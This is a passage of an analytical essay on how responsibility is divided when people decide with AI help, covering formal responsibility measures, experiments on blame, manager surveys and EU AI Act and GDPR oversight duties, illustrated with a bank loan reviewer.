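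The shares also shrink as the number of parties grows. If a refusal needed mistakes by thirty people, each would have a share of 1/30 but would still score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. A bank could therefore reduce every employee's share by splitting the work into smaller jobs, which is a good reason not to treat a share as a measure of blame. An exact calculation for thirty parties involves more than a billion possible sets of parties, so *MACIE* samples sets at random instead.

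A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a party's absence. If the reviewer's absence means that the recommendation goes out unchecked, the system produces the refusal without her, so her share is 0 and the system's is 1. If we compare her with a reviewer who does the job properly, her share is 1/2. So we have to decide what she ought to have done before we can calculate her share.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) distinguishes what a group of people caused from what the group was able to affect, and uses the Shapley value to divide the group's responsibility among its members. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individuals when the results of their actions depend partly on chance.

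*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports another objection, that people who contribute more to a task may end up with more of the blame. For example, a reviewer who took on the hardest files to help her colleagues would probably be involved in more of the bank's mistakes than they would.

### How much the person adds to the machine

A bank deciding whether to employ a reviewer needs to know how much she would contribute on average, before anything has gone wrong. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the 1/(k + 1) score cannot be used for this because it applies to one known outcome and leaves out chance. They propose a measure based on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty.

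For a decision with several possible results, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each result. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit. One that is certain has an entropy of zero. Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility as

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. If the recommendation always settles the decision, the person scores 0. If the recommendation reveals nothing about the decision, she scores 1.

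Suppose the system recommends granting 120 loans and refusing 120, and the reviewer reverses six recommendations of each kind. She has reversed 5 per cent of the total. Half the applicants still get loans, so H(Z) is one bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 95 per cent chance that she follows it and a 5 per cent chance that she does not:

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits

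Her score is about 29 per cent, even though she changes only one decision in twenty, because the recommendation cannot be used to predict which ones she will change. She would score 8 per cent if she reversed 1 per cent of decisions in the same even way, and 72 per cent if she reversed 20 per cent.

The score does not depend on whether her reversals are right, so she would get 29 per cent whether all twelve were corrections or all twelve were mistakes. A reviewer who ignored the files and decided by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent. A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision.

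A reviewer who worked out every case herself and always agreed with the system would score 0, and so would one who never opened a file. Douer and Meyer accurately call what they measure the person's "unique" contribution, but their score does not distinguish between these two reviewers, whereas a test with matching files could.

Douer and Meyer calculate an operator's share of responsibility when she uses an autonomous weapon that she can always overrule. They assume that she is rational, knows how good the weapon is and has her own source of information. If she and the weapon's designers want the same things, her share depends mainly on how well she and the weapon can each tell targets from non-targets. Once the weapon is more than twice as good at this as she is, her share falls below 20 per cent.

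If a weapon is built to pursue different goals from its operator's, her share of responsibility can rise even when it is much better than she is at recognising targets, because she has reason to distrust its recommendations. Similarly, the bank's reviewer might rely less on an accurate system if it would refuse a loan at a 20 per cent chance of default and she would refuse one only at 33 per cent.

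The calculation leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so the operator's share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. If she had only a second to react, the two arrangements would be very different. The model also assumes that the person and the system do not change, so a bank whose reviewer was learning or becoming complacent would have to keep recalculating her score.

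### What people contribute and what they think they contribute

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the measure on students at Tel Aviv University. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors. Each saw a rectangle and decided whether to accept or reject the item it represented. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed a system's classification. Each student worked with a weak system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied how much the lengths overlapped, so that half the students were weak judges and half were strong ones.

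Each student did 100 trials with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility that an ideally rational person would have and compared it with what the students did.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
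|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak students who worked with a strong system contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better to look only at the signal. Their high score resembles that of the bank's reviewer, who leaves 16 errors a day when the system alone would have made 12. A company that set its reviewers a target for this kind of responsibility could easily make its decisions worse.

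In a second experiment, 30 students who were weak judges worked with two strong systems. One system weighed mistakes as the students did, and with it their measured share of responsibility was 43 per cent, again far above the predicted 12. The other was so biased towards flagging defects that it also flagged 65 per cent of the sound items. The students relied on it much less, as the model predicted, and their measured share was 85 per cent, compared with a predicted 73.

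Over the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured averages was 0.98, which shows that the model ranks situations well. Its estimates can still be far off, as when it predicted 12 per cent and the measured figure was 46 per cent.

The students also rated how much they had relied on the system and how much it had added. In the first experiment, the weak students rated their own responsibility at 4.3 on a seven-point scale with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one. Across the six conditions, average ratings correlated closely with measured contributions (0.94). But the ratings depended most on how good the system seemed, and less on what the students actually contributed. So a reviewer who admires the bank's system may think she adds little even when she changes many decisions.

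Most of these questions were about contribution rather than guilt, and nobody had been harmed. One, however, was whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the weak system. For the strong system, it averaged 5.0 among strong students and 4.3 among weak ones. Even the weak students, who should have contributed only 12 per cent, leaned slightly towards agreement on average.

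### Why a contribution is not blame

The van buyer also helped to cause the refusal, because the bank could not have refused her if she had not applied. Changing that one act would have prevented the harm, so she scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, the same as the reviewer. Nobody would blame her, because she had no duty to protect herself from the bank's mistakes, but the formula does not include duties.

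The score also doesn't account for opportunity. Two reviewers who confirm the same bad recommendation both score 1, even if one had sixteen minutes to find the invoices and the other had two.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew in a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility her act would have across the situations she thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely she thought each one. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks all the rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

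The bank manager's degree of blame depends on whether the calculation uses the beliefs he had or the ones he should have had. Suppose reading the manual would have shown him a 30 per cent chance that the bank would wrongly refuse someone like the van buyer because its reviewer was short of time. The time limit would score 1 if that happened and 0 otherwise, so his degree of blame would be 0.3. But he filed the manual unread and assumed the system was sound, so his degree of blame is 0 on his actual beliefs. Chockler and Halpern give the similar example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects, and they expect lawyers to argue over whether to use what the doctor believed or what he should have believed.

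Philosophers have already debated this question. Zimmerman and Rosen would start from what the manager believed, and FitzPatrick from what the manager could reasonably have been expected to find out. The formula turns their disagreement into a choice between 0 and 0.3 but gives no reason to prefer either.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions also ignore a person's intentions and the alternatives available to her. They say that President Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

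*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a broader framework by Franklin and colleagues (2022) with nine factors: causality, role, knowledge, objective foreseeability, capability, intent, desire, autonomy and character. The list is sensible, but to turn it into one percentage, someone would have to weight the factors and decide, for example, how much carelessness is as bad as a little malice. People who disagreed about the blame would then disagree about the weights.

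### Drawing responsibility instead of measuring it

Porter and colleagues use diagrams to distinguish between kinds of responsibility. Each labelled line between an actor and an occurrence represents a claim that the actor is responsible for it in a particular sense. The diagrams start with causes, then add people's roles and duties, then possible legal liability, and finally moral responsibility. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but the diagrams never assign it duties, liability or moral responsibility.

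In their hypothetical example, a person on shore controls a crewless ship. She sees it heading for another vessel, but the connection fails before she can change its course, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Its cameras are covered in salt because of poor maintenance, its software cannot identify the other vessel in time, and several sailors die in the collision.

The operator's failure to send a command is one of the causes, but she could not have sent it, so the calculation assigns her no moral responsibility for that failure. If she could have raised an alarm and did not, that omission is counted separately. The ship's owner probably could have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely, and so may be morally responsible for not cleaning them. What the manufacturer's staff could have known when it decided the software was safe is a separate question.

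A table can do much the same for the van buyer's refusal.

| | A cause of the refusal? | A duty to prevent it? | A fair chance to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Yes | No, only a task | It cannot be morally responsible |
| The reviewer | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, in two minutes |
| The manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reading the manual and allowing more time |
| The developer | Yes | Yes | Partly, by testing the system and warning the bank |
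| The van buyer | Yes | No | Yes, but only by not applying |

Everyone in the table could score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The table shows, without a calculation, why the applicant should complain first to the manager. It also shows where more evidence would help, since a test with other reviewers could replace "doubtful" with a firmer answer.

Porter and colleagues' diagrams do not rank the causes, though the method allows discussion of how much each contributed and whether that should affect liability or blame. Someone who must split a bill between the bank and the developer will still need a number. She could first exclude everyone who had no duty or no fair chance to prevent the harm. She would then have to decide who bears the system's share before the Shapley value would be useful.

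## Whom people blame when a joint decision goes wrong

Psychologists have studied how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system when a joint decision goes wrong, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, participants assign more blame to someone who worked with AI, and in others they assign less.

It matters whose judgement the researchers measured. Observers help decide who loses a job or pays damages, and the blame people assign themselves may affect how carefully they check a machine's work.

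### Observers of a loan team

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested a case much like the van buyer's. Across four online experiments, 1,801 participants read about a team of two that made a mistake while processing loan applications. Some read about two humans, and others about a human and an AI system. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

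Some participants judged the team as observers, while others imagined that they belonged to it.

| Who judged | The team's mistake | Human's share with a human teammate | Human's share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | Falsified clients' finances and lent them too much | 51 | 65 |
| Observers | Put the wrong numbers on files | 54 | 65 |
| Observers | Discriminated against applicants | 55 | 64 |
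| Team members | Discriminated against applicants (first experiment) | 41 | 48 |
| Team members | Lent clients more than they could repay | 48 | 59 |
| Team members | Discriminated against applicants (fourth experiment) | 45 | 56 |

Observers gave the human 9 to 13 more points when the teammate was an AI system, a moderate effect by the usual conventions (0.40 to 0.71 standard deviations). It made no significant difference whether the mistake harmed clients or only made colleagues work overtime.

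Nyilasy and colleagues think people see AI as tightly constrained, and so see the human as the one who was free to choose. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, a difference in it statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's share rose. In another experiment, the human's share did not depend on how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. But the researchers never varied how much freedom the AI had, so the evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

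Observers also disagreed more than the averages show. Most left the slider near the middle when two humans had falsified the figures, but answers were about twice as spread out when one of the pair was an AI system.

Because the slider divides blame between two teammates, the experiments show that people blame the human more relative to the teammate, but not necessarily more overall. An observer who thinks two human colleagues are each fully to blame would leave the slider at 50. If software replaced one of them, and she thought software could not be to blame, she would move the slider to 100, even though she blamed the remaining human no more than before. Participants also could not use the slider to blame the bank or the developer. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and they tested only lending.

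### An assistant that people call a tool

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports the opposite result. Its 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that had priority. The driver's AI assistant was either off or gave warnings by speaking or vibrating the steering wheel. The cars crashed in some versions but not others. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately, on scales from −100 to 100, so blaming one did not require them to excuse the other.

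After a crash, the driver's average responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver still scored 68 points more than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points, and participants rated the two about equally responsible. Participants therefore gave the assistant much more credit for a success than blame for a failure. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference. Yet participants in every version described the assistant as a tool, and people do not normally hold tools responsible.

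Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people the crash story with a device that did not use AI, to test whether any warning device would have the same effect. Turning this device on did not raise its responsibility rating and, if anything, lowered it. This is good evidence that people held the assistant partly responsible because it was AI.

The evidence that AI reduces the driver's responsibility is less clear. With the ordinary device on, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points. This drop was not significant in the main statistical model, but its 95 per cent interval ran from about 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. An ordinary warning may therefore also reduce the driver's responsibility, though perhaps by less than an AI warning does.

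Observers also pay attention to how much of the work the AI did. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 about a fictional legal case in which a human reviewer had confirmed a recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions of the case and rated the responsibility of the reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

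| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents for the reviewer | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and revise | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.9 | 4.8 |

In the last version, which is closest to the bank's arrangement, participants held the AI more responsible than the human. But the versions differed in what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so the experiment cannot show which difference changed how participants assigned blame. The responsibility score also combined legal responsibility, blame and the duty to prevent errors, although a party can have one of these without the others. Liu and Li report that they left out 18 of the 318 people who entered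 the recruitment process, and that they can no longer establish why, or whether any of the 18 had already read a version of the case.

### Paying to punish

People who answer by moving a slider have no money at stake, so they may say things they would not act on. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Sixty people each chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, that urged one of the two choices.

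A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated these choices. For each combination of advice and behaviour, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker. The researchers carried out one decision from each of a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators.

People who kept everything lost about 16 points on average if they had received no advice, 13 if they had followed advice to be selfish, and 18 if they had ignored advice to share. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the loss modestly. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no detectable difference.

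The evaluators also divided 100 points of responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they gave a human adviser 38 points and an AI adviser 36. Leib and colleagues ask why evaluators held people who followed human advice slightly less responsible than people who followed AI advice, but punished both equally. Perhaps evaluators did not want to pay for extra punishment, or perhaps they thought less about the adviser when they could punish only the decision-maker.

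They also suggest that the difference may have been too small to affect punishment, and the figures support this. People who followed a human's selfish advice received about 22 points less of the responsibility than people who were selfish against a human's advice, and evaluators spent 1.9 fewer points punishing them. At that rate, a 2-point difference in responsibility would change spending by less than 0.2 points. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a one-point difference in spending, so their results are compatible with people punishing in proportion to the responsibility they assign.

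The decision-makers in this experiment chose to be selfish, whereas the bank's reviewer made a mistake, so her blame may not be reduced by the same amount.

### How people judge themselves

When participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments imagined themselves on the loan team, they took 7 to 10 more points of responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. They still protected themselves to some extent. In the experiment that directly compared team members' and observers' views, participants working with AI gave themselves 56 points, while observers gave a team member called Jo 64. The mistake was imaginary, so nobody's job depended on the answer.

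In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. The screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash.

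Participants with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else did. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause it. Those with two options did not feel significantly less responsible than those with six. Participants with one option could reject it, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions.

According to the abstract, participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but the paper's results include a significant difference in those views between the one-option and six-option groups.

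In the tenth emergency, participants with six options had no more power to prevent the crash than those with one. This suggests that people's sense of responsibility depends on how much choice they appear to have rather than how much control they actually have. However, participants with more options had also crashed more often in the earlier rounds, which may have made them feel more responsible. If the appearance of choice is enough, a screen with "confirm" and "reverse" buttons could make the bank's reviewer feel responsible even when two minutes is too short to choose between them.

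Feeling responsible may not make people more careful, and some managers do not seem to feel responsible at all. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues gave 1,261 managers and executives the same documents, which contained planted errors. The researchers told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that a colleague called Alex had, and others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

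The differences were small across the whole sample, but managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked Alex-3's work 16 per cent less intensively than the unnamed tool's. Wiles believes that these managers did not see catching an AI employee's errors as their responsibility, according to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026). They could blame the technical staff, or the executives who had brought the AI in. Researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the 16 per cent figure, because it comes from a subgroup and only 813 of the responses were counted as reliable.

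Managing people and AI together may also change how managers think about right and wrong. *Beyond Efficiency*, a Journal of Management Studies piece in which He, Ni, Zhao and Qin summarise their work, reports four studies in the United States and China, including experiments and a field survey. They argue that such managers have to switch between human standards, such as fairness and empathy, and machine standards, such as efficiency and accuracy. Managers may then come to think that moral rules depend on the context, and behave less ethically as a result. The effect was weaker among managers who strongly prefer definite answers.

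The summary gives no effect sizes, so the danger could be slight. If it is real, though, it affects the person that leading from behind relies on. The bank's manager is supposed to answer for the refusals, but he might come to judge them only by how many files the system clears. The researchers recommend deciding in advance who is responsible for AI-assisted outcomes.

### Managers who cannot agree

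Many companies have not decided who should answer for an AI agent's serious mistakes. In October 2026 the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania published *The Adaptive Advantage*, which included a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter said the employee using the agent should. Another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10 per cent named the vendor, and about 10 per cent were unsure.

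Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* adds that 48 per cent of the managers let AI do work only if a person approves it first, 35 per cent use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17 per cent let it act on its own under monitoring or spot checks. Most of them therefore keep a person in the decision, but they do not agree that this person should answer for it. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the Wharton report, said that when he asks senior executives who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

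A survey by the communications company 8x8 seems to show more agreement, though it asked who does take the blame, whereas Wharton asked who should. CIO Dive reports that more than half of the roughly 2,500 technology executives surveyed said their organisation holds its chief information officer responsible for AI errors. Technology executives may be especially aware of blame that falls on their own department.

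Authority is also unclear, which makes it hard to hold the right person to account for a decision. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which only 34 per cent of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between the experiments comes from differences in what they compared. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Longin and colleagues compared an AI assistant that was on with one that was off. An observer might hold the bank's reviewer wholly responsible if she worked alone, 65 per cent responsible if she worked with AI, and 50 per cent responsible if she worked with a colleague. AI would then reduce her responsibility compared with working alone but increase it compared with working with a colleague.

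The advice experiment fits this ordering, since people held the human adviser slightly more responsible than the AI one. The gap was only 2 points, compared with about 10 on the loan team, perhaps because human and AI advisers both leave the final choice to someone else.

Blame also depends on how much participants are told about each party's role. The loan stories did not explain who had done what, so participants had to rely on general beliefs about people and machines. The legal case described each party's role, and participants adjusted their ratings to match. If people blame whoever seems free to choose, then blame should move towards the AI as the human's role shrinks, as it did in the legal case. Nyilasy and colleagues also think their effect might reverse if a company gave the AI broad authority or restricted what the human could do.

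People may blame someone more for having the power to intervene, even if that person didn't use it. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* mentions research in which people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake merely because the system had a manual mode. A "reverse" button could likewise lead people to blame the bank's reviewer more, even if she had no time to use it.

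The managers in Wiles's experiment may have felt less responsible than the imaginary loan officers because they had more people to blame. The loan officers, using a slider, could blame only themselves or the AI.

This reconciliation is plausible but untested. A direct test would put the same mistake in four stories, in which the reviewer works alone, with ordinary software, with AI or with a colleague. Participants would rate the reviewer, her partner, the bank and the developer on separate scales. If the ordering is right, they would blame the reviewer most when she works alone and least when she works with a colleague.

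### Being blamed and being to blame

Leib and colleagues divide research on AI ethics into normative work on how AI ought to behave and descriptive work on how it affects people. Experiments on blame are descriptive, so they can show that most people blame the reviewer, but not whether most people are right to blame her.

Some of the judgements in these experiments are hard to defend. Participants gave responsibility to a warning device when the story called it AI, but not when it was an ordinary device doing much the same job. Even if they assumed the AI device was more capable, that would not justify the difference, because a driver who receives a better warning would normally have less excuse for crashing. The people overseeing the drone apparently felt responsible because they could choose among several actions, even though none could have prevented the last crash.

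The loan experiments show the problem most clearly, because nobody could have known who was at fault. Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants should therefore have split responsibility equally, on average. That would be reasonable for two human colleagues, but it assumes that an AI system can bear half the responsibility. If it cannot, its half does not automatically pass to the human, because it may belong to the manager who set the time limit, to the developer or to nobody. Participants who move the slider towards the human because the machine cannot be blamed put that person in a moral crumple zone.

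For the same reason, these results do not settle whether responsibility gaps exist. People may always find someone to blame, even when no one is responsible, as Danaher feared. The disagreement among business leaders does not prove that there is a gap either. The employee, her manager and the risk team could all be partly responsible, in which case each group of respondents was partly right.

Public opinion still matters somewhat to the philosophical arguments, because many of them appeal to what "we" would think. Kiener's argument about the blameless lorry driver, for example, would lose some of its support if a survey found that most people did not expect the driver to answer to the child's parents. Philosophers who tie responsibility to attitudes such as resentment have another reason to care what people feel. But they usually ask when resentment is fitting, and it is not fitting when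 it is based on a mistake about what the reviewer could see. Opinions count for more if people still hold them after learning the facts of the case, and most of these experiments gave participants very few facts.

The findings are more directly useful for predicting whom people will blame. A bank that pairs a reviewer with an AI system should expect customers, colleagues and perhaps the reviewer herself to blame her for mistakes she had little chance of catching. The bank could reduce this blame by stating in each refusal letter how much time and information she had and who set those limits.

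## How regulations and professional rules assign responsibility in advance

A bank that wants to settle who is responsible for what before it refuses anyone can draw on existing rules. Legislators, courts, armies and medical regulators have already set out what each party must do when people decide with the help of AI. Most of these rules concern role responsibility, so breaking one does not by itself prove blame, and someone who follows them all may still deserve blame.

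A person with a duty to oversee a system needs time to review its output, information to judge it by, and authority to change the result. The main rules usually give overseers authority and sometimes information, but hardly ever mention time.

### What the developer must build

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts many of its duties on the organisations that make and use "high-risk" systems. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, lists automated creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, so the loan system would count as high-risk if the bank used it in the EU. The developer would be the "provider" and the bank the "deployer".

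Under the amended text of Article 14 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build in safeguards, such as a screen that hides the recommendation until the reviewer has read the file, and can also specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, such as a second reader for certain files. It must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

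| What the overseer must be able to do | The loan reviewer's position |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it | The manual explains a weakness, but the manager filed it unread |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | A notice on her screen could remind her |
| Interpret the output correctly | She may not know that there is a 20 per cent line |
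| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can reverse any recommendation |
| Interrupt the system or stop it safely | Only her superiors can switch it off |

The developer has done fairly well when judged against this list. It should have made the 20 per cent threshold clear to the person applying it, but the bank is mostly responsible for the unread manual and the missing stop control.

The second row is the weakest. Research that Green cites found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit reminders, so a developer could add the notice without changing how the reviewer works.

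The meaning of "effectively" is also unclear. Suppose the reviewer has all five abilities and still misses eight of the day's 12 errors. The developer can reply that Article 14 requires it to enable oversight and that it has done so. Green would answer that nobody should call oversight effective without evidence that it catches errors. His reading fits the word better, but no court has had to choose between the two because the duty does not yet apply.

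Legislators require more than one person's approval for one use, remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick faces out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Loan decisions have no similar requirement. EU or national legislators can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match can do great harm in those settings.

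### What the bank must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The bank must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide about them.

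The duty to follow instructions applies to the manager if the manual told the bank to have someone examine every refusal of a person with a short credit history. It applies less clearly if the manual only warned that the system underrates such people. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Discriminatory refusals would probably count as such a danger, but refusals of people who have simply not borrowed before might not.

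This duty to suspend may do more good than a duty to check each case. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) describes Robodebt, a system the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It compared people's benefits with their annual tax records, and anyone who could not prove it wrong received a debt. Its calculations were faulty, and in November 2019 the Federal Court ruled the system unlawful. Constantino thinks that proper human oversight might have prevented the worst consequences. A clerk confirming one debt at a time would probably not have prevented them, because the fault was in the method and each sum would have looked correct. Preventing them required someone to look at the complaints together and stop the system.

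Under Article 26, however, a financial institution fulfils its duty to monitor the system if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules therefore determine whether a bank has to look for wrong refusals, and banking supervisors have traditionally worried more about bad loans than about creditworthy customers being refused.

Article 26 does not mention time. One could argue that "support" includes it, because a trained reviewer with full authority but only two minutes per file cannot do the job. The bank could answer that the Act preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. It has a strong motive to argue this, because spending sixteen minutes on each of 240 files would take 64 hours a day and require eight reviewers instead of one.

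The provider could close the gap by writing a minimum review time into its instructions, which the bank would then have to follow. But a provider has little reason to tell buyers that its software needs eight people to check it. The European Commission is better placed to act because the amended Act requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26, and those guidelines could state that support includes enough time to examine a case.

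### When the duties begin, and for whom

The high-risk duties were due to apply to systems like the bank's from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties for Annex III uses, including credit assessment, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

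If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. So if the bank bought the loan system in 2025 and the developer never redesigns it, Articles 14 and 26 may never cover it. Whether retraining a system on new repayments changes its design is debatable. The exemption gives a private bank a reason to keep an old system, even if it has faults. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

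The amendment also softened the general duty of providers and deployers to ensure that people using AI on their behalf understand it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but no longer have to ensure it. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained still applies.

All these duties fall on organisations, or on people who run a business in their own name. National authorities can penalise "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, but not an employee like the reviewer. Her duties come from her employment contract, not from Article 26, and the Act does not stop the bank from dismissing her for an error that was likely because she had only two minutes for the review.

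The Act also does not determine who is morally to blame. Constantino points out that it does not define accountability, though its preamble refers to ethics guidelines that do. He argues that developers and deployers share the duty of human oversight, and disagrees with those who read Article 14 as applying to developers alone. He seems right about the purpose of the rules, since a stop button is useless if nobody has permission to press it. But this reading only identifies which organisations had duties, and a fine would show only that one of them had failed. The manager might be personally blameless because head office had forbidden him to change the timetable. And if the Act did not apply because the system was too old, he could be just as much to blame for ignoring the manual.

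### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives the van buyer a protection of her own, which the AI Act mostly does not. Article 22, as the National Law Review summarises it, prohibits fully automated decisions based on personal data that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone, unless that person consents or certain other conditions hold. One such condition is that the decision is necessary for a contract. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this is a prohibition in principle, so it protects her even if she never invokes it.

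The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that this word had long caused concern because an organisation might avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process or splitting the process between two companies.

The EU's Court of Justice considered how responsibility is split between the company that produces a score and the lender that acts on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a lender turned down a consumer because of his score, and that he wanted to know the logic behind it and to have the data erased. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that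 any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would have made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency would know that but would have made no decision. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

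How far this helps the van buyer depends on who runs the loan system. Suppose the developer runs it as a service and sends the bank each applicant's chance of default. The reviewer confirms 228 of 240 recommendations, or 95 per cent, which suggests that the reviewer draws strongly on the score. The developer may then be making automated decisions itself, although it has never refused anyone a loan. That rate is not conclusive, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a good system most of the time. The test with matched files would be better evidence.

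If the bank runs the software itself, there is no third party, and the SCHUFA judgment does not directly settle the matter. The question is then whether the reviewer's confirmation stops the refusal from being "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities have said in guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer has the authority and probably the competence, but two minutes may be too short for a meaningful review.

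If the bank lost this argument, it could still use the system, but only under one of the exceptions. If it relied on consent or on the decision being necessary for a contract, it would have to let the van buyer put her case, contest the refusal and have a person intervene. That would help her, because she could send in her three years of invoices. It would help less if the same reviewer spent only another two minutes on her case, and Article 22 does not specify how long a reviewer must spend.

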